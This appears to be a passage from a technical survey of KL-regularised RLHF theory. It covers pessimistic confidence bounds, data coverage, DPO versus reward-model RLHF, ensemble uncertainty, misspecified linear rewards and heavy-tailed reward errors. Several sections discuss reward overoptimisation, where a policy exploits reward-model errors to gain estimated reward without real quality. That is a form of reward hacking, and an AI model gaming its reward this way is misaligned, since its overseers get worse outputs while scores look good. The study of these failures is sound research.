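A confidence bound depends on the baseline v from which it measures uncertainty, but not on the reference policy. The table shows the regularised suboptimality after the labeller's mistake, with η = 1, n = 10,000 and the radius w_n = 0.05 used earlier.

| Learner | Matching reference | Uniform reference |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.00009 | 0.60 |
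| Separate deductions, v = features of a₃ | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| Separate deductions, v = features of a₂ | 0.0004 | 1.30 |
| One deduction per policy, v = reference average | 0.0004 | 0.12 |

With the matching reference, every learner does well, and the deductions add only a little error. With the uniform reference, the result depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is that of a₂. This puts the large deductions on a₃ and a₄, because they differ from a₂ in the direction the data barely cover. The learner therefore shifts to the two bad actions and loses more than twice as much as the plug-in policy. The theorem for pessimistic maximum likelihood still holds with this baseline, but its bound is too large to be useful.

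The baseline a₃ works well once the penalty is weak. At η = 10 with the uniform reference, the learner that uses it loses 0.003, compared with 1.00 for the plug-in policy. With the matching reference at η = 10, the same deductions make the learner almost always choose a₃. At n = 1,000,000 its regularised suboptimality is 0.51, compared with 0.0006 for the plug-in policy, but its true reward is higher, at 0 compared with −0.93. The plug-in policy has low regularised suboptimality because the regularised optimum is nearly as bad as the reference policy.

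### Common but untested, rare but well estimated

The baseline a₃ succeeds even though the data contain a₃ only once and a₄ never. The features of a₄ minus those of a₃ are (0,1,0), which is also the difference between a₁ and a₂, so the n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ also measure how much better a₄ is than a₃. With linear rewards, coverage depends on which feature directions the comparisons test, and this can't always be judged from how often a response appears.

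Suppose a response has two features, one for being long and one for being a bulleted list. The data came from an older model that never wrote lists, so every comparison is between a short plain answer, (0,0), and a long plain answer, (1,0). The new reference policy writes a long list, (1,1), half the time and each plain answer a quarter of the time. The true weights are 0.3 and −0.2, so the rewards are 0 for a short plain answer, 0.3 for a long plain answer and 0.1 for a long list.

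The comparisons determine the first weight, but every value of the second fits them equally well. If the learner happens to give long lists a reward of 1, then at η = 5 the plug-in policy writes them 98% of the time, while the optimal policy writes them 38% of the time. The regularised suboptimality is 0.18 no matter how many comparisons the learner has. The KL penalty for always writing lists is only log(2)/5 = 0.14, because lists are already common under the reference policy.

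A lower confidence bound with long plain answers as the baseline rules out lists entirely and loses 0.09, which is better than the bad guess. A learner that sets any undetermined weight to zero loses only 0.02, because zero is close to the true weight of −0.2.

Now suppose the reference policy does generate the comparisons. It writes short plain answers, long plain answers and short lists, (0,1), 33% of the time each, and long lists 1% of the time. The squared feature norm of the difference between a long list and a long plain answer is 2.9. It would be 3.0 even if the dataset contained no long lists, because comparing short lists with short plain answers measures the same difference. At η = 10, the KL penalty for always writing long lists is log(100)/10 = 0.46 at every sample size. The confidence deduction relative to a long plain answer is 0.08 at w_n = 0.05 and shrinks as the dataset grows.

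Song and colleagues prove that a policy can use such coverage. In their linear example, the dataset never contains the best response, but the features of the responses it does contain still cover every policy. DPO gives the best response positive probability without raising the probability of any response in the dataset. Practitioners sometimes see the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall during training, so this can be a sign of correct extrapolation. If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, the same behaviour can shift probability to bad responses.

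### Comparisons measure only differences

The last example depends on the short plain answers. Without them, it becomes the three-action bandit from the opening section, where no two common responses differ only in the second feature, so the corresponding squared norm is 51.0.

Some of the information that comparisons leave out is irrelevant. Song and colleagues note that a learner can at best estimate the reward up to a prompt-dependent shift, which doesn't affect the plug-in policy. The weights of features that depend only on the prompt don't affect it either, so a separate deduction for each response should use a baseline for the same prompt. Otherwise it penalises uncertainty that is irrelevant to the choice of response.

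When the comparisons never connect some responses, the data cannot show how their rewards compare. Suppose four responses have unrelated rewards, and half of the comparisons are between a and b and the other half between c and d. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, and the reference policy is uniform, so C is 1. But the data contain no information about whether the first pair is better than the second. If a and b have rewards of 0.8, c and d have rewards of 0.2, and the estimate swaps these values, the plug-in policy loses 0.54 at η = 5, whatever the sample size. The theorem of Wu and colleagues therefore requires the two responses in a comparison to be independent draws. Unlike C, the coefficient κ reflects the problem. It is infinite because Σ is zero in the direction that separates the pairs.

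Zhu and colleagues describe this condition using a graph with a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair. For unrelated rewards on a single prompt, Σ is the graph's Laplacian matrix, and the comparisons determine all the reward differences if the graph is connected. Some differences may still be uncertain. If eleven responses form a chain and each of the ten links has a tenth of the comparisons, the squared feature norm of the difference between the two ends is 100. If a tenth of the comparisons were instead between the two ends, it would be at most 10.

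### Coverage for DPO and for RLHF with a reward model

Song and colleagues return to the case where the reference policy supplies the data and ask how much it must cover. They compare DPO with what they call online RLHF, which fits a reward to the fixed comparisons and then optimises a KL-penalised objective on responses sampled from the current policy. The sampling requires no new labels, so successful training produces the plug-in policy.

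The global coverage condition bounds the density ratio of every possible policy to the reference policy, so it fails whenever the reference policy gives some response zero probability. DPO can then provably return a policy whose regularised value is minus infinity, even if its implicit reward is accurate on responses from the reference policy.

The construction has three responses, and the reference policy can produce only the first two. DPO's implicit reward is slightly too low for both, so their probabilities sum to less than 1. The remaining probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. At η = 10, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability there. The DPO loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on the policy's probabilities for responses in the dataset.

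RLHF with a reward model avoids this failure because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own responses. If the learned rewards are at most R′ in absolute value, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is at most 2ηR′, so it is enough for the reference policy to cover the policies within that divergence. If C_KL is the largest density ratio of those policies to the reference policy, and ε² is the mean squared reward error under the reference policy, the regularised suboptimality is at most of order C_KL·ε. This is a slow rate, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues later proved a fast one under the same kind of condition. The guarantee requires bounded learned rewards, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising them.

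In the linear theory, DPO returns the plug-in policy if the candidate policies are the reference policy reweighted by exp(η·θ·φ). DPO's implicit rewards for two responses then differ by θ times their feature difference, so DPO fits the same logistic regression. The failure requires a more flexible policy class, such as a neural network, that can give probability to responses the reference policy never produces.

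For such models, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty on unlabelled responses from the current policy. They test it on summarisation with two Pythia models:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
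| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

In the chat experiment with responses from other models, DPO lowers Llama 3's average score from 8.10 to 7.75 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. HyPO leaves the score almost unchanged at 8.09. Both methods improve the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark. The experiments support applying the penalty to the policy's own responses, but they include no pessimistic learner.

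### The conjecture about the plug-in policy

Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone is not enough for the plug-in policy, because a policy with bounded KL divergence from the reference policy can still have an exponentially large density ratio to it. Earlier work had shown that this coverage is enough for learners with explicit pessimism, but Song and colleagues consider that algorithm to require too much computation for language models.

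Liu's failure theorem confirms a version of the conjecture for observed rewards and weak penalties. For comparisons, Wu and colleagues proved that the plug-in policy's loss falls as 1/n if the reference policy generates both responses, η is fixed and the set of candidate rewards does not grow, although the constant may be enormous. The conjecture can therefore hold for comparisons only if η or the set of candidates grows with the data, or if the required sample size must not be exponential in η.

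## What confidence bounds cost, and what happens when the linear model is wrong

A confidence bound would have protected the learner in most of the failures described so far. But KL-PCB's general guarantee worsens faster than the plug-in policy's as the number of features grows, and developers can only approximate the confidence bound for a neural reward model. Both guarantees also assume that the true reward belongs to the learner's class of reward functions.

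### A second factor of d

If the rewards are linear in d features and the reference policy generates the data, KL-PCB's loss is at most 2η·β_n²·E_π*[D²]. Both β_n² and the average of D² grow with d.

The first, β_n², is proportional to log N/n. For linear rewards, Zhao and colleagues put log N at about d, up to a logarithmic factor. D² is the squared feature norm φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, and its average under the reference policy is

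E_ref[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ] = trace(Σ⁻¹·E_ref[φφᵀ]) = trace(I) = d.

No response is more than C* times as likely under π* as under the reference policy, so the average under π* is at most C*·d. KL-PCB's bound is therefore of order η·C*·d²/n.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order η·exp(2η)·log N/n for the plug-in policy, or η·exp(2η)·d/n for linear rewards. The two bounds are equal when exp(2η) = C*·d, which means η = 3.1 for d = 100 and C* = 5. The table lists the sample sizes needed for a loss of 0.1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column uses exp(η), which is enough for the plug-in proof.

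| η | KL-PCB | Plug-in, exp(2η) | Plug-in, exp(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 million | 110,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 60,000 |
| 4 | 2.0 million | 12 million | 220,000 |
| 6 | 3.0 million | 980 million | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 5.0 million | 4.9 × 10¹² | 220 million |

With exp(η), the crossover moves to η = 6.2. Keeping the constants for direct ratings moves it to 7.6, because the deduction can double the reward error. The crossover rises logarithmically with d, so with 4,096 features it still lies between 5 and 11, depending on the version. Developers who use learned rewards often choose η between 10 and 33, where KL-PCB has the better bound if C* stays near 5. But C* can be as large as exp(η), and then KL-PCB's bound is never better than the plug-in bound with exp(η).

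Both are upper bounds, and either can be far above the actual loss. In the three-action bandit, C*·d is 100, while the average D² under π* is 2.9. The plug-in policy needs exponentially many samples only on some problems.

The guarantee with the fast rate can also require more samples than a slower one. Xiong and colleagues' single deduction per policy averages the features before taking the norm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this norm is at most √C*, with no factor of d, so the loss is of order √(C*·d/n). A loss of 0.1 therefore requires about 50,000 samples at every η, compared with 1.5 million for KL-PCB at η = 3. KL-PCB's bound is better only for losses below 1/(ηd), which is 0.003 here. However, the single deduction is harder to optimise.

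### Widths that cover the whole class

The extra factor of d comes from β_n, which limits the error of every reward function in the class at once. Ji and colleagues point out that a width like this over-penalises when the actions share no features. The error in one action's average rating then depends only on that action's own ratings, so a separate interval for each action is enough.

Suppose there is one prompt and 20 actions, each action has 500 ratings, and δ = 0.05. KL-PCB's class-wide deduction is 3.9, almost four times the reward range, while the per-action deduction is 0.23. In the general bound, log N is about SA and the average D² can reach SAC*, so the bound becomes η·(SA)²·C*/n. Per-action widths remove one factor of SA and make the rate optimal up to logarithmic factors.

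A similar change helps with linear rewards if there are few responses. If rating noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the error in one response's estimated reward has a standard deviation of ‖φ‖/√n, whatever d is. With d = 100, the 95% confidence ellipsoid allows for errors of 11.2 standard deviations in every direction. If only 1,000 responses matter, separate intervals of 4.6 standard deviations cover them all. The logarithm of the number of responses then replaces the factor d in β_n², which lowers the crossover with exp(2η) from 3.1 to about 1.8.

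Language models can produce too many responses for a separate confidence interval on each one to work. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each interval would have to extend 47 standard deviations from the estimate, so the ellipsoid gives a smaller deduction from the estimated reward.

### Computing a width for a neural reward model

Calculating a confidence bound takes little computation when rewards are linear. With 4,096 features, Σ has about 17 million entries. After inverting it once, the learner performs about 17 million multiplications per response, while a language model with seven billion parameters performs billions for a single token. Wu and colleagues object that confidence bounds require too much computation, but they exempt linear rewards and small sets of unrelated actions.

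Their objection does apply when training changes the features. D is defined as a maximum over pairs of reward functions, so computing it exactly for a neural network would mean solving a new optimisation problem for every response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes two practical substitutes:

- **Last-layer covariance.** The developer freezes the network below its last layer and treats the rest as a linear model. This needs one pass through the network and a calculation on the order of d² steps, but it ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves.
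- **Ensembles.** The developer trains several reward models and measures how much they disagree. With five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Reducing that to 10% would take about 200 models.

Both work only if the measured variance tracks the real error. Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake, and when they do, their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. Hard labels make calibration worse, because a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99% confidence.

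Developers also have to turn the disagreement into a deduction. Common rules use the ensemble's mean, its lowest score, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens* derives all three from the pessimistic reward

−(1/η)·log E[exp(−η·r)],

where the average runs over the ensemble. This tends to the mean as η approaches zero and to the lowest score as η grows. For normally distributed scores, it gives the deduction of ησ²/2 mentioned earlier. Applied to other scores, that variance rule can go badly wrong at the values of η that developers use. If eight of ten models give a response a score of 1 and two give it 0, then at η = 10 the exact formula gives 0.16. The variance rule gives −0.09, which is lower than any model's score.

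### Experiments with language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the term overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their policies' scores under a stronger "gold" reward model fell once the KL divergence grew too large. Later experiments test whether an uncertainty penalty adds anything to the KL penalty.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a reward model (PURM) that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from the mean and train a three-billion-parameter model with PPO on the KL-regularised objective. A judge model compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4o's.

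| Reward used with the KL penalty | Steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five models | 896 | 47.0% |
| Mean of five minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| PURM with its penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

With a single reward model, performance declines after about 600 steps despite the KL penalty. Averaging five models delays the decline as much as the two pessimistic ensemble rules do, so the delay there comes from averaging, not the deduction. The deduction raises the highest win rate by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Taking the minimum works best among the ensemble rules here, although *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that it can be conservative enough to hurt performance.

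PURM's gain is larger and seems to come from the penalty. When Sun and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero, PURM performs about as well as the single reward model. A weight of 10 works best, and at 50 the policy fails to learn a stable strategy.

But PURM's penalty measures how much a response's predicted reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, not a confidence width. Suppose most responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Another response with that distribution has an overlap of 1 with them, so it loses 10 at the best penalty weight. A response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has an overlap of only 0.05 and loses 0.5, although its reward is much less certain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for this particular penalty than for lower confidence bounds.

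Sun and colleagues also test whether the uncertainty estimates rise on unfamiliar data, such as mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. PURM's uncertainty is clearly higher there than on ordinary chat data. The ensemble's uncertainty is about the same on all of these datasets, including the chat data, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to detect unfamiliar responses.

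Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) separate the two kinds of protection more clearly in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They use adversarial training to make the reward model pessimistic. In each step, the reward model scores 64 sampled responses per prompt, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to a reference response. A second term keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons, so scores stay high only where the comparisons support them.

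They then train one-billion-parameter summarisation models with PPO, with and without a KL penalty. A judge model compares the summaries with human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The KL penalty and the pessimistic reward each prevent the collapse on their own, but using both gives a worse result than using one. The pessimistic policy without a KL penalty moves very far from the reference policy and still performs well, so a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. The difference between 40.2% and 40.8% is too small to favour either method. The KL penalty is either on or off in this comparison, so a weaker one might combine better with the pessimistic reward.

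The second task is to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and its true reward is available. The pessimistic method without a KL penalty reaches 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. Of the two experiments, this one gives stronger evidence that pessimism can replace the KL penalty when reward is the only measure of success. Neither experiment measures regularised suboptimality, the quantity in the fast-rate theorems.

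### When the true reward is not linear

A confidence set contains the true reward only if the model can represent that reward. Suppose a learner assumes that reward is proportional to length, r = θ·x, where x is the length. Short, medium and long responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 0.5 and 0.2. The reference policy produces them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of the time, and the learner fits θ to ratings of these responses.

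No θ fits both 0.5 and 0.2, so every confidence set for θ excludes the truth. With plenty of data, least squares gives θ = 0.47 and estimates the reward of a long response as 0.94. The table uses the illustrative radius 5/√n from earlier sections and ignores the noise in θ.

| Ratings | Deduction for a long response | Lower confidence bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.37 | −0.43 | 0.2 |
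| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.2 |

Beyond about 340 ratings, the lower confidence bound is higher than the true reward, and the gap grows with more data. This happens because the bound's deduction covers only noise and shrinks as ratings accumulate, while the error from the linear model's poor fit remains.

A strong KL penalty still limits the loss. With unlimited data, the plug-in policy produces long responses 2% of the time at η = 1, with a loss of 0.004, and 69% of the time at η = 10, with a loss of 0.41. KL-PCB ends up with the same policy because its deduction has vanished.

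The misfit also affects the two proofs differently. The plug-in argument bounds the loss by (η/2)·exp(η)·E_ref[Δ²] for any estimate between 0 and 1, even if the true reward is outside the class. Least squares can reduce E_ref[Δ²] only to the smallest value the class allows, which is 0.006 here, so the guarantee stops improving at some point but remains valid. KL-PCB's correlation argument requires the lowered estimate to be at or below the true reward for every response, and a misfit breaks that condition.

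Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, repair the confidence width for learners that collect their own ratings. They assume that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, and they add ζ to an optimistic learner's bonus. The total regret over T rounds is of order

η·(d_E·log(NT/δ) + T·ζ²),

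where d_E measures the complexity of the class. The average loss per round therefore settles at about ηζ². With ζ = 0.05, this is 0.0075 at η = 3 and 0.115 at η = 46. The square makes a small misfit cheap under a strong KL penalty, but the advantage over a cost of order ζ disappears once η exceeds 1/ζ.

For a fixed dataset, subtracting ζ instead of adding it does not guarantee a lower bound on the true reward. In the length example, the best uniform fit has θ = 0.23 and ζ = 0.27. Subtracting 0.27 from the long response's fitted reward of 0.94 leaves 0.67, still far above its true reward of 0.2, because least squares mostly fits the common responses and gives the rare one little weight. For linear least squares with unlimited data, subtracting ζ·(1 + D) is enough. The fitted reward differs from the best uniform fit by at most ζ in root mean square over the data, and therefore by at most ζ·D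 on a single response. The best uniform fit can itself differ from the true reward by up to ζ, which gives the total of ζ·(1 + D). For a long response D is 2.7, so the deduction is 1.0.

The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of it with different values of ζ and selecting among them as results come in, but this isn't possible offline because there are no new results.

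### Heavy-tailed errors

Much larger errors can make even a strong KL penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for rewards that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. If a policy raises the total probability of all responses with reward above t from p to c/t, the average reward rises by at least about c, because each of these responses earns more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p). With heavy tails, this bound goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in reward remains.

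The table shows this for c = 1. The probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Tail | t | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 4.6 |
| Heavy | 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 9.2 |
| Light | 100 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 91 |
| Light | 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9,982 |

If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy gains estimated reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but is no better than it. Increasing c can make this gain arbitrarily large. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Clipping the rewards rules them out, but it can make the reward inaccurate when extreme outcomes matter, as with a trading agent's profits and losses.

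The last column suggests limiting a Rényi divergence as a remedy. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), so it is sensitive to large density ratios, as the χ² penalty is. In the heavy-tailed case it rises with t, while the KL divergence falls. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 prevents unbounded reward inflation for sub-Weibull tails. This class includes some heavy tails but not the power law in the table.

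Current reward models may not have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines two open models, with 1.4 billion and seven billion parameters. The larger model's rewards look approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards finds a maximum of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The best sequence is so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4, and this would add 0.019 to the average reward.

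Light-tailed errors are not enough to prevent overoptimisation. The paper proves that true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Overoptimisation still happens, and the paper attributes it to errors that depend on quality. For example, suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The reward is then unbiased at every quality level, but the highest scores come almost entirely from this middle group, so the average quality of the selected responses approaches 1 as the learner raises the score threshold. The paper gives this limit as zero, but responses at the upper end of the group need smaller errors to reach a high score, and smaller errors are more common.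 If such errors come from a wrong model and not from missing data, more comparisons shrink the confidence width but leave the errors in place, so the width can't reveal them.
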